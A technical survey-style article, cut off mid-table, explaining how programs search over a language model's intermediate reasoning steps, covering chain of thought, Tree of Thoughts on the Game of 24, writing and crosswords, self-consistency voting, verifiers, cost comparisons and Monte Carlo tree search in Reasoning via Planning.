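# Search over intermediate reasoning steps in large language models

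## How a language model can search over reasoning steps

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Most people who use one to solve a problem take the single answer it returns. In search over reasoning steps, a surrounding program instead has the model write several possible next steps, scores them, continues from the better ones, and may return to an earlier point when a line of work fails. A *reasoning step*, which much of the literature calls a "thought", is a piece of text, from a few words to a paragraph, that takes a problem part of the way to its answer. Debate also uses extra computation to solve a problem, either among several copies of a model that read one another's answers ("Debate among copies of a model") or between two debaters with opposing answers ("Debate before a judge").

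Starting in the 1950s, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon described problem solving as search through a tree of partial solutions, with rules of thumb for choosing which branch to follow. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) based its framework for language models on that account, and most later work uses the paper's vocabulary.

### One chain, written token by token

Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. A program picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole text x of n tokens is therefore a product:

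p(x) = p(x[1]) · p(x[2] | x[1]) · … · p(x[n] | x[1], …, x[n−1])

The program never deletes a token once it has picked it. A setting called temperature controls how it picks each one. At zero, the program always takes the most likely token. Above zero, it draws at random according to the probabilities, so two runs on the same problem can take different routes, and search methods rely on this variation.

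A *chain of thought* is one sequence of reasoning steps followed by an answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) obtained such chains by putting a few examples with written-out steps before the question. One question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. When the example before it gave only an answer, the model replied 27. When the same example also showed its steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

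Two of their control experiments help explain why this works. Prompting the model to write a row of dots as long as the equation it needed gave about the same accuracy as writing no steps, and so did having it write the reasoning after the answer. Extra computation alone therefore does not explain the gain; the model has to write out the content of the steps before it answers. In 2022 the gain appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). That limit no longer holds. The models in the next experiments have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and they write long chains of reasoning to solve competition mathematics problems.

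A single chain is weak because each step depends on the steps before it, so a wrong step becomes a premise for the rest. If a solution needs ten steps, each right with probability 0.95, and no later step repairs an earlier one, the chain is right about 60% of the time. Yao and colleagues saw an extreme case in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four given numbers. About 60% of GPT-4's chains had already failed after the first step, that is, after three words such as "4 + 9".

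GPT-4 dates from 2023. Developers train later *reasoning models* by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to write long chains before answering. These models often stop and reconsider, but the small ones, at least, recover from early errors less well than their fluency suggests. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model a correct solution as its first step, with the explicit statement of the answer removed, and it reached the right answer 94.8% of the time. When they changed the result in that text by 1 or 10, accuracy fell to 28.5%. This is a harsh test, since the "first step" is a nearly finished solution with a false number in it. On the team's own benchmark of flawed first steps, eight models lost at most 11.4%.

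Sampling again from an earlier step can correct some failed reasoning chains, which supports the case for search. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model, with human checks, mark each step in the chains of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. More than 85% of errors began in the first 30% of the chain. They then returned to the last valid step before the error and sampled new continuations. In over 20% of the failed chains, at least one continuation reached the correct answer, so the model was able to finish from that step but had continued wrongly the first time. For the other failures, a search would have to go back further or sample more continuations, and might still fail.

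### States and the four choices

Going back requires a record of where one was. Yao and colleagues define a *state* as

s = [x, z₁, …, zᵢ]

where x is the problem and z₁ to zᵢ are the steps written so far. Each state is one node of a tree. The root is the bare problem [x], and adding a step to a state creates a child. A search method then has to settle four things.

The designer of a search has to decide what counts as a step. In *Tree of Thoughts*, a step is a word or two in a crossword, one equation in a number puzzle, and a whole writing plan in a prose task ("Tree of Thoughts on number puzzles, writing and crosswords"). A step should be small enough for the model to write well and to produce varied candidates, so a whole book is usually too big. It should also be large enough to judge whether it helped, which is usually not possible with a single token.

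The *generator* is the model or prompt that proposes next steps. It can sample several continuations independently, which suits long steps because two samples are rarely the same. For short steps, independent samples repeat one another, so it works better to ask for a list of different options in one call. However, Sharon (2026) points out in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* that models tend to fill these lists with variations on a few likely ideas.

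The *evaluator* scores or compares states, and it comes in three kinds. The easiest to set up is the model's own judgement, where the model is prompted to rate a state as sure, likely or unable to reach the goal, or to pick the best of several states. A trained scorer is a separate model fitted to examples of good and bad work, such as a *process reward model*, which scores every reasoning step. An *exact checker* is a program that gives reliable results, such as an arithmetic routine or the Lean proof checker. Exact checkers are the most trustworthy but the least widely available, especially for unfinished work. Sharon tabulated a dozen applications of search to language models and found that programs checked the finished answers, but none calculated how promising a partial solution was from an explicit model of the task, and models estimated this instead.

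The remaining choice is the search algorithm, which decides what to extend next.

### Three ways through a small tree

Take the numbers 2, 5 and 7, with the task of making 24 by using each once. Suppose the generator proposes three first steps and two continuations of each, and the evaluator gives the first steps these (invented) scores:

| First step | Numbers left | Score | Possible second steps |
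|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2 × 7 = 14 | 5, 14 | 0.6 | 14 + 5 = 19; 14 − 5 = 9 |
| B: 5 + 7 = 12 | 2, 12 | 0.5 | 12 + 2 = 14; 12 × 2 = 24 |
| C: 2 × 5 = 10 | 7, 10 | 0.2 | 10 + 7 = 17; 10 − 7 = 3 |

Only B leads to 24, but the evaluator slightly prefers A, perhaps because 14 and 5 look close to the target.

*Breadth-first search* extends every state at one level before it moves to the next. Here it generates A, B and C, then all six second steps, and finds 24 among them. It cannot miss a solution that is in the tree, but the number of states grows quickly with depth. With five proposals per state, a tree ten steps deep has almost ten million states on its last level.

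*Beam search* keeps only the b best states after each step. With b = 2, it keeps A and B, writes four second steps and finds 24. It writes seven steps in total, compared with nine for breadth-first search. With b = 1, it keeps only A, reaches 19 and 9, and fails because it cannot reopen B after dropping it. The method is popular because the number of states grows only in proportion to depth. *Tree of Thoughts* uses the name "breadth-first search" for a procedure that keeps the five best states in the Game of 24. Sharon classes this procedure as beam search, and the distinction matters because beam search, unlike breadth-first search, can miss a solution that is in the tree.

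*Depth-first search* follows the most promising state to its end before it looks at alternatives. It extends A, reaches 19 and then 9, returns to the root (*backtracking*), extends B, tries 14 and then reaches 24. The evaluator's mistake about A only wasted some work. In practice, depth-first search also never opens a branch that scores below a set threshold. If the evaluator had scored B at 0.3 and the threshold had been 0.4, the search would have failed, as the narrow beam did. Monte Carlo tree search depends less on a single score, because it picks branches by their average past reward plus a bonus for rarely tried branches ("Monte Carlo tree search on block stacking: Reasoning via Planning").

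### Voting over complete chains

Any such search has to justify itself against something much simpler. *Self-consistency*, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced, samples m independent chains, ignores the reasoning and returns the most frequent answer:

ŷ = arg max over y of Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = y]

Here yᵢ is the answer of chain i, and 1[yᵢ = y] equals 1 when that answer is y and 0 otherwise. Sound chains should agree on an answer more often than mistaken ones, even when their steps differ. The method needs answers that can be checked for a match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. With 40 chains, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

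Those results are from 2022, and strong models now make few errors on such problems for a vote to correct. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025), voting over 15 chains raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the 500 problems of MATH-500 from 98% to 99.6%, using about 15 times the tokens. Because the model's score was already near the maximum, this result provides little evidence about voting on hard problems.

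The arithmetic is plainest with two possible answers. If each chain is right with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

P₃ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For five chains, P₅ = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)². At p = 0.6, the majority of three is right 64.8% of the time and the majority of five 68.3%. At p = 0.4, the same formulas give 35.2% and 31.7%. Voting amplifies whichever answer the model is already most likely to give. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) show in *Reasoning in Token Economies* that, as chains are added, the chance of a correct majority tends to 1 when p is above 0.5 and to 0 when it is below. A benchmark contains problems of both kinds, so its average score levels off between 0 and 1.

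When a question has many possible answers, the correct one needs only to be the most common to win a vote. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that voting can still succeed when each sample has a probability of only p = 0.3 of being correct. If the other 70% is spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each has 7%, and the correct answer wins with enough samples. If a single wrong answer has 35%, however, that answer wins. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) finds this second pattern on hard science problems, where more samples only reinforce the wrong vote.

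How often wrong answers coincide also depends on the model. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. On MATH-500, the chance that two wrong answers to a problem matched rose from 0.297 to 0.487 in the larger model with reasoning on, and it rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks. Agreement among reasoning chains is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. This did little harm in practice, because reasoning also left far fewer problems on which the model was mostly wrong. Althoubi also tested eight models with seven schemes that weight votes by the model's confidence, and none of the schemes reliably beat a plain count.

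### Finding an answer and recognising it

A vote can lose a correct answer that is sitting among the samples. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how often this happens. They call the share of problems with at least one correct sample *coverage*. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the best of their methods for picking one answer went from 40.50% to 41.41%. The model is old, but the gap has a general form, which Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes as

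P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(it is selected, given that it exists)

The first factor, coverage, is the chance that at least one of N samples is right. If each sample is right with probability p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Using an average solve rate for p overestimates coverage when some problems are harder than others. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average, which would give 96% coverage in ten tries if all problems were equally hard. Iyengar gets 61% from the actual solve rates, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

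The second factor depends on the evaluator. *Best-of-n* samples n complete answers and returns the one the evaluator scores highest. Iyengar also treats a simpler rule, which picks at random among the answers a checker accepts. Let the checker accept a correct answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. Then success after N samples is

S = (a / s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), with a = τp and s = τp + f(1 − p)

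S cannot exceed a/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct, however large N becomes. For a problem with p = 0.27 and a checker with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, this limit is 77%, and S already reaches 75% with ten samples. With an exact checker, f is zero and the limit disappears, so in formal proof any increase in coverage also increases the number of problems solved.

Whether checking helps can depend on which model does it. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) drew four chains per problem from small open-weight models and had a checker compare the competing answers. Using a stronger model as the checker improved on the majority vote by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points on three benchmarks. When each small model checked its own chains under the same prompt, accuracy fell by 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points. Someone who has the stronger model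 could instead give it the problem directly. Still, the result suggests caution in tree search, where a model often scores its own unfinished work and a low score removes a branch before it has produced an answer.

### Counting the cost

All these methods use extra computation to improve accuracy, and how much they use depends on how it is measured. In their 2024 framework, Wang and colleagues distinguish the number of calls to the model, the total number of tokens read and generated, and the price, since providers may charge different rates for reading and generating tokens. Waiting time is a separate measure because calls that do not depend on one another can run at once. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, recommend reporting generation, evaluation, exact checking and elapsed time separately.

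The puzzle with 2, 5 and 7 shows how much the choice matters. Say the problem statement takes 200 tokens, each step 20 and each score 10. Beam search with b = 2 makes three calls to propose steps and three to score the first steps, while a program checks the final sums for nothing. Compare it with six independent chains of two steps each:

| | Beam search, b = 2 | Six chains and a vote |
|---|---|---|
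| Calls | 6 | 6 |
| Tokens generated | 170 | 240 |
| Tokens read | 1,300 | 200 |
| Rounds of waiting | 3 | 1 |

The search and the six chains use the same number of calls. The search generates fewer tokens but uses more than three times as many in total, because the model keeps no memory between calls and each call must include the whole state, whereas the six chains can share one reading of the problem. Software that stores the processed form of a shared beginning avoids some of this repeated reading, most easily in depth-first search, which keeps extending the same text. An *equal-cost comparison*, which allows every method the same amount of computation, must therefore specify how it measures computation for its result to be meaningful.

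## Tree of Thoughts on number puzzles, writing and crosswords

In May 2023 Yao and colleagues tested tree search on GPT-4, then the strongest language model. They picked three tasks because GPT-4 did badly on them: the Game of 24, a writing exercise with fixed endings, and 5 × 5 crosswords. They did not train the model. A short program called it many times, stored the states and decided which to extend. The 2023 scores are a poor guide to what models can do today, but the experiments remain useful because several of them changed one part of the search at a time.

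### Proposing and judging steps

The generator can draw k next steps separately from the same prompt,

z⁽ʲ⁾ ~ p(z | s), for j = 1, …, k

or write all k of them in a single reply,

[z⁽¹⁾, …, z⁽ᵏ⁾] ~ p(z⁽¹⁾, …, z⁽ᵏ⁾ | s)

where s is the state and "~" means "drawn from". In a single reply, each suggestion comes after the earlier ones in the same text, so the model can avoid repeating them.

When the model judges each state on its own, the program turns a label such as "maybe" into a number. The prompt encourages the model to look ahead briefly (5, 5 and 14 are fine, because 5 + 5 + 14 = 24) and use common sense (1, 2 and 3 are too small to reach 24). Voting for the best of several states suits prose, because it is easier to say which of two passages is more coherent than to score either one. However, as Sharon points out, a vote only ranks the states in that prompt and gives no score for comparing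 them with states elsewhere in the tree. With either method, the program can repeat the question and combine the answers, which uses more tokens but reduces noise.

The three tasks used these parts in different combinations:

| | Game of 24 | Writing | Crosswords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 100 puzzles | 100 sets of sentences | 20 puzzles |
| One step | An equation | A plan for the passage | A word in the grid |
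| Proposing | List in one reply | Five separate samples | Lists from five prompts |
| Judging | Score per state | Five votes | Score per state, clue by clue |
| Search | Beam, width 5 | Beam, width 1 | Depth-first, up to 100 steps |

### One puzzle worked through

The player in the Game of 24 must use each number exactly once. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is:

| Step | Numbers left |
|---|---|
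| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, 6 |
| 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 |

The first step 4 + 9 = 13 looks just as reasonable, but it leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24. Combining the two 13s gives 26, 0, 169 or 1, and none of these makes 24 with the 10. Combining the 10 with a 13 gives 23, 3, −3, 130, 10/13 or 13/10, and none of these makes 24 with the other 13. A chain of thought that begins with this step will therefore fail, even if all its later arithmetic is correct.

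The tree search runs as follows:

1. The program gives the model the remaining numbers and asks for possible next equations. The same prompt, with one worked example, serves at all three levels.
2. For every resulting state, it asks three times whether the numbers left can reach 24.
3. It keeps the five states with the best scores and drops the rest.
4. It repeats this until each state has one number left, and returns the best.

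A good evaluator would label the state 10, 13, 13 "impossible". If it labels the state "maybe" instead, the beam still has room for four others, and the search fails only if none of the five can lead to a solution.

An ordinary program can solve this puzzle instantly, without a language model, by trying every path. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair gives up to six results: a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients. That makes at most 36 possible first steps. Three numbers allow up to 18 steps and two numbers allow up to 6, so the whole tree has at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 paths. The puzzle is still a good test of the method because a program can check any answer and because one bad early step makes the later steps useless.

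### What the search gained on the Game of 24

Yao and colleagues took 1,362 puzzles that a website had sorted by how long people take to solve them, and tested on puzzles 901 to 1,000, which are fairly hard.

| Method (GPT-4, May 2023) | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One direct answer | 7.3% |
| One chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Vote over 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Direct answer with up to 10 corrections | 27% |
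| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree search, width 1 | 45% |
| Tree search, width 5 | 74% |

At width 1, the program keeps only one state after each step, yet it solved 45% of the puzzles. Much of the gain therefore came from proposing several equations and choosing among them at each step. Keeping more states added another 29 percentage points.

"Best of 100" counts a puzzle as solved if any of the hundred answers is right. The comparison is realistic here because a program can check whether an expression equals 24 and uses the right numbers, so anyone could sample a hundred chains and pick out a correct one. Normally it would be unrealistic, since the selection relies on the true answer. The 49% solved this way is the baseline for tree search.

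The 49% also implies that the puzzles differ widely in difficulty for GPT-4, which failed on all hundred chains for roughly half of them. If every chain had a 4% chance on every puzzle, a hundred chains would solve about 98% of the puzzles (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰). Since tree search solved 74 of the same 100 puzzles, it must have solved at least 25 on which none of the hundred chains succeeded. This is the best evidence in the experiment that search can find answers that plain sampling misses.

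The costs are harder to interpret:

| Per puzzle | Tokens generated | Tokens read | Cost | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 direct answers | 1,800 | 1,000 | $0.13 | 33% |
| 100 chains | 6,700 | 2,200 | $0.47 | 49% |
| Tree search, width 5 | 5,500 | 1,400 | $0.74 | 74% |

The tree search apparently used fewer tokens of both kinds than the hundred chains but cost 57% more. That is impossible at a single set of prices, so the token counts and dollar figures cannot both cover the same calls. By the dollar figures, each solved puzzle cost $1.00 with tree search, $0.96 with chains and $0.39 with direct answers. Sampling more direct answers might not have closed the gap, because each further sample adds less than the one before. A later rerun gave the methods equal budgets ("The methods compared at equal cost").

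To find out which part of the search limited it, Yao and colleagues swapped in GPT-3.5, a weaker model, for one role at a time:

| Generator | Evaluator | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19% |

Using the weaker evaluator lowered the score by 10 points, while using the weaker generator lowered it by 43. Tree of Thoughts concluded that proposing steps was the bottleneck. This makes sense, since an evaluator can only choose among the states it receives. But the test compared only two models, so it doesn't show how much a perfect evaluator would have raised the score.

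In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran three search methods on the same 100 puzzles, changing only the model's judgement, which they replaced with an exact one that a program can compute for this game. All three methods solved more puzzles, and their scores varied less from run to run. So the model's errors of judgement had also kept these searches from solving some puzzles.

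### Writing towards fixed endings

For the writing task, GPT-4 received four random sentences and had to write a coherent passage of four paragraphs, each ending with one of those sentences. In a two-level search, the model wrote five plans and voted five times for the best, then wrote five passages from the winning plan and voted again.

No program can check whether a passage is coherent, so Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 mark each one from 1 to 10 and averaged five marks. Direct writing scored 6.19, planning before writing (the chain of thought) 6.93, and tree search 7.56. The same model wrote the passages, voted on them and marked them, so it may have preferred what its own votes had selected. A blind comparison by some of the team partly addresses this concern. They preferred the tree search passage in 41 pairs and the chain of thought passage in 21, and found 38 pairs about equal. If the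 readers had no preference, a split as uneven as 41 to 21 would occur only about 2% of the time. However, the readers had all worked on the paper, and outsiders might have judged differently.

Repeated rewriting, a simpler method, scored slightly higher than tree search on the writing task, and this is the result that least supports the argument for search. The program showed GPT-4 its latest passage, asked whether it was perfectly coherent and, if not, had the model rewrite it, up to five times. This raised the score for direct writing from 6.19 to 7.67, compared with 7.56 for tree search. Rewriting the output of tree search raised its score to 7.91. Tree search generated about 4,000 tokens per passage, against 900 for a single plan and passage. The human readers did not compare tree search with rewriting. These scores give no reason to choose tree search over a few rewrites, but they give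 some reason to use both.

On the Game of 24, correction did much worse, reaching only 27% even though the program told the model each time that its answer was wrong. Sharon's explanation is that rewriting lets the model see the whole piece and repair it, which helps when the draft is basically sound. But rewriting rarely makes the large change needed when the draft is wrong from the start. For example, an equation that begins with 4 + 9 cannot be fixed at the end. Sharon also notes a weakness of search on open-ended tasks, which is that voting discards lower-ranked plans that may have been good.

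### Crosswords and the value of going back

The crosswords had five words across and five down, so a full solution took up to ten steps. At each state, the program worked out which letters the remaining words already had and asked the model five times which word to fill in next and how confident it was. It combined the replies into a ranked list and followed the top suggestion.

The program also asked the model whether any word could still fit each unfilled clue. Suppose the first two rows read "tasks" and "motor". The first column then begins "tm", and its clue is "To heap". No common English word starts that way. The answer is presumably "amass", which would make "tasks" the mistake. The program abandons this partial grid and every grid that builds on it, then goes back to try another word. After at most 100 steps, it printed the fullest grid it had reached.

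| Version | Letters right | Words right | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.7% | 14% | 0% |
| Chain of thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Tree search | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| Tree search, best grid chosen with the true answer | 82.4% | 67.5% | 35% |
| Tree search without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| Tree search without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |

With 20 puzzles, each one changes the success rate by five percentage points. Solving 4 of 20 is compatible with a true success rate from about 6% to 44%, so the figures for words and letters are more reliable than the figure for whole puzzles.

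Pruning helped overall, because without it the search spent its 100 steps in hopeless branches. But pruning also discarded correct work, as when GPT-4 took the correct answer "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". Without pruning, the search found the full solution to four puzzles, three of which the pruned search could not solve. It output only one of those solutions, because the rule for choosing the final grid picked the wrong grid for the other three puzzles.

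The version without backtracking kept filling in the most promising clue and could overwrite earlier words. It got 20% of words right, hardly better than a single chain. Yao and colleagues see this as confirming that backtracking matters, and it probably does, but this version also stopped after 20 steps instead of 100. The lower step limit may explain some of the drop in accuracy.

### Easier questions, and two related methods

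Tree of Thoughts added little on tasks that GPT-4 already handled well. Yao and colleagues tested it on 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and 100 from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that depend on general knowledge. For each question, the model proposed five strategies, voted on them, wrote five solutions and voted again. Accuracy rose from 86% with a chain of thought to 90% on GSM8K, and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA. The team thought the main obstacle on StrategyQA was missing knowledge, which voting among strategies cannot supply. They advised reserving the method for problems that are hard to solve with a chain of thought, or for smaller models.

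Two other groups arrived at similar ideas at about the same time. Jieyi Long's *Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought* (2023) adds a separate controller that determines when to continue and when to go back. This controller can be trained with reinforcement learning, whereas in Yao's method a person fixes the search rule in advance. Long tested the approach on Sudoku.

Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, write each step of a mathematics problem as program code and run a beam search with some randomness. They rank the steps by combining the probability the model gave them with the model's judgement of whether they are right. Yao and colleagues rightly object that steps in code would not suit a task like creative writing, but in mathematics, running the code does the arithmetic, so the model doesn't have to.

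### The same method in the terms of classical search

Sharon translates all this into the language of heuristic search, a field with decades of results on how to explore trees. Its algorithms usually rank a state n by

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of reaching the state and h(n) an estimate of the cost still to come. If h never exceeds the true remaining cost, the well-known algorithm A* is certain to return the cheapest solution.

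Tree of Thoughts has no such guarantee. In all three tasks g is zero, and the model estimates a state's chance of success rather than a cost. Sharon shows how to convert that chance into a cost by taking its −log, so a 90% chance becomes a cost of 0.11 and a 10% chance becomes 2.30. The estimate can still be too high or too low, so the conversion does not provide the guarantee.

The translation also shows that the search can duplicate work. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, a search can take 13 − 9 = 4 and then 10 − 4 = 6, or do the same subtractions in the opposite order. Both routes leave 4 and 6, but a program that compares only the written steps treats the results as two states, which can take up two of the five places in the beam.

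Hamm and Ajanovic (2026), in *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, measured how much of the Game of 24 tree a search could skip. They borrowed a rule from automated planning based on a state's features, such as which numbers remain. A state's novelty is the size of the smallest combination of its features that no earlier state had. A low number means that something simple about the state is new, and the rule discards states whose number is too high. The average puzzle had 3,698 states, and the rule could discard 88.2% of them. For tasks without clearly defined features, they ask the model whether a state is new compared with the earlier ones. This takes an extra prompt per state, so it is worthwhile only if the tree shrinks enough.

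Another option is to stop asking the model for judgements. Sharon describes Levin tree search, which always extends the state with the smallest value of

d(n) / π(n)

where d(n) is its depth and π(n) is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to its steps. A state two steps deep, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, has the value 2 / 0.2 = 10. It goes ahead of a state one step deep with probability 0.05, whose value is 20. These probabilities come free with the generated text. The method relies on the assumption that likely steps are good steps, and on the Game of 24 GPT-4's favourite first steps were often fatal.

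### Where the tests stand now

The Game of 24 stayed hard for ordinary language models without search for at least another year. *MDToC* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, released in 2024, solved 9% of puzzles with a chain of thought and 88% with Tree of Thoughts. Researchers still test new search methods on the puzzle. The method in *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) solved 81%, using about 15,300 tokens per puzzle.

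Reasoning models have since removed most of the need for an outside search program on this puzzle. Potatmitis and colleagues gave the original 100 puzzles to twelve such models with a plain prompt. The best solved 95.9%, compared with 74% for GPT-4 with tree search, and the weakest solved none. They also ran ten methods, including tree search, on GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model without long reasoning, and scores ranged from 0.4% to 21.3%. On this puzzle, the choice of model now matters far more than the choice of search method. Some of the lowest scores may reflect misread answers rather than failed arithmetic, since clearer prompts and better parsing of the output raised every method's average across the benchmark's tasks.

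Models scored lower in an earlier test. In June 2025, *A Fragile Number Sense* (Rahman and Mishra, 2025) tested three reasoning models on 50 puzzles without letting them use code. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 76%, o3 54% and DeepSeek R1 47%. On the harder half, o3 solved only 22%. The most common error was to declare that a puzzle had no solution, and a model that did so once became more likely to do it again. Rahman and Mishra saw trial and error as a lasting weakness of language models. But they put 25 puzzles into each prompt, so one mistake could lead to others, and the later score of 95.9% makes their view hard to defend.

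In *MIRAGE* (2026), even an ordinary model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 99.2% on a different set of puzzles in a single run. The method first selects a perspective from which to approach the problem. It needed an average of only 1.13 perspectives per puzzle, so it did hardly any searching.

Reasoning models search inside their own text. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the search tree from the reasoning chains of Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on the Game of 24. The tree was wide and shallow, as the model tried one combination after another from the original four numbers. It often rechecked the same result or returned to a combination it had already rejected. In the typical failure, it wrote a correct solution and then gave a different, invalid one as its answer. The section "Search written out in one chain: Stream of Search, o1 and DeepSeek-R1" covers how models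 learn to search like this, partly on Countdown, a related puzzle.

There is less evidence on crosswords, and it is older. Specialised programs could already solve them before 2023. *CrossWordBench* (2025) cites the Berkeley Crossword Solver of 2022, which combines a trained language model with a method for reconciling crossing words. In October 2025, *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization* still used the original 20 puzzles to compare Tree of Thoughts with a model trained to produce words from clues.

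On other 5 × 5 puzzles, in *LR^2Bench* (2025), the early reasoning model o1-mini got 58.8% of words right and completed 4% of grids. Mistral Large, which is not a reasoning model, got 68.8% and 6% with a ninth of the tokens. Both models date from 2024, so current models may score differently. The results suggest that crosswords depend heavily on vocabulary, and that a longer chain of thought helps little when a model doesn't know a word, such as when it takes "agend" for a typing error.

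## Monte Carlo tree search on block stacking: Reasoning via Planning

Tree of Thoughts rated an unfinished solution by asking the model how promising it looked. In the same month, May 2023, *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu et al., 2023) introduced Reasoning via Planning (RAP), which plays a solution forward to its end and uses the results to rate the earlier steps. RAP uses *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), an algorithm first developed for game-playing programs.

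The main test was Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which a hand moves blocks one at a time until the stacks match a goal. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down on the table, stack it on another block or unstack it. It can only move a block that has nothing on top. Suppose a red, a blue and a green block are all on the table, and the goal is red on blue and blue on green. The solution takes four actions: pick up blue, stack it on green, pick up red, stack it on blue. A plan that begins by stacking red on blue meets half the goal immediately, but the hand then cannot move blue because red is on top of it.

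### The model as its own simulator

RAP uses one language model in two roles. With one prompt, the model proposes or scores an action a in a state s. With another, it predicts the state s′ that follows:

s′ ~ p(s′ | s, a)

Hao and colleagues call the model in this second role a "world model". For example, the prompt describes some blocks and the action "pick up the brown block", and the model writes that the hand now holds the brown block. A state in RAP is a description of the current situation, whereas in Tree of Thoughts it was the list of steps so far. The program can then present the rest of the task as a new, shorter problem without the history.

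| Task | State | Action | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Positions of the blocks | A move | The new positions |
| GSM8K | Values worked out so far | A sub-question | Its answer |
| PrOntoQA | A fact: "Sally is a butterfly" | A rule: "Butterflies are lepidopterans" | A new fact: "Sally is a lepidopteran" |

PrOntoQA is a set of logic puzzles about whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The term "world model" is an overstatement for GSM8K, where predicting the next state just means answering a sub-question, much as in an ordinary chain of thought.

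### The four phases

MCTS builds its tree over many iterations. For each action a in a state s, it stores Q(s, a), an estimate of the expected reward after that action. It also counts the visits to each state.

*Selection.* The program starts at the root and picks one child at each level until it reaches a state that has no children yet. At each level it takes the action with the largest value of

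Q(s, a) + w · √(ln N(s) / N(c))

where N(s) is the number of visits to s, N(c) is the number of visits to the child c that the action leads to, and w is a weight. The first term favours actions that have gone well. The second is a bonus that shrinks as the child receives more visits. With w = 1 and 10 visits to s, two children might compare like this:

| Child | Q | Visits | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
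| First | 0.6 | 7 | 0.57 | 1.17 |
| Second | 0.5 | 3 | 0.88 | 1.38 |

The search visits the second child next, although its value is lower. If that value stays at 0.5, the search visits the second child three times before returning to the first. With w = 0.1, it would have chosen the first child instead.

The rule would divide by zero for a child with no visits, so RAP gives such a child a starting value from a reward that takes little computation. Hao and colleagues considered this crucial because they could run only 10 or 20 iterations per problem.

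In the expansion step, the program adds children to the selected state. It collects several possible actions, and the model predicts the state each one leads to.

In the *simulation* phase, the program continues from there to the end of the problem or to a depth limit, which is called a *rollout*. At each step it generates several actions and follows the one with the highest immediate reward, leaving out any reward that is slow to compute.

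*Back-propagation.* The program passes the rewards back along the path and updates Q for every action on it. In standard MCTS, Q is an average over all visits. On GSM8K and PrOntoQA, RAP instead takes the mean reward along each path and keeps the best mean so far. If one path through a step has rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 and another has 0.8 and 0.2, the means are 0.7 and 0.5, so Q is 0.7. Keeping the best mean makes sense for a puzzle, where one good continuation is enough, but not for a game, where the opponent would avoid that continuation.

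In the three-block example, an early iteration might stack red on blue and reach the depth limit with half the goal met. Meanwhile, the bonus for picking up blue grows, so a later iteration tries that move and finds the full solution. When the iterations run out, the program has to choose one path from the tree, and the path with the highest reward was often the best choice.

### Scoring a step

Hao and colleagues combined four kinds of reward, depending on the task:

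| Reward | How the program computes it | Used on |
|---|---|---|
| Action likelihood | Log of the probability that the model gives the action | Blocksworld |
| Agreement | Share of sampled answers that match the most common one | GSM8K |
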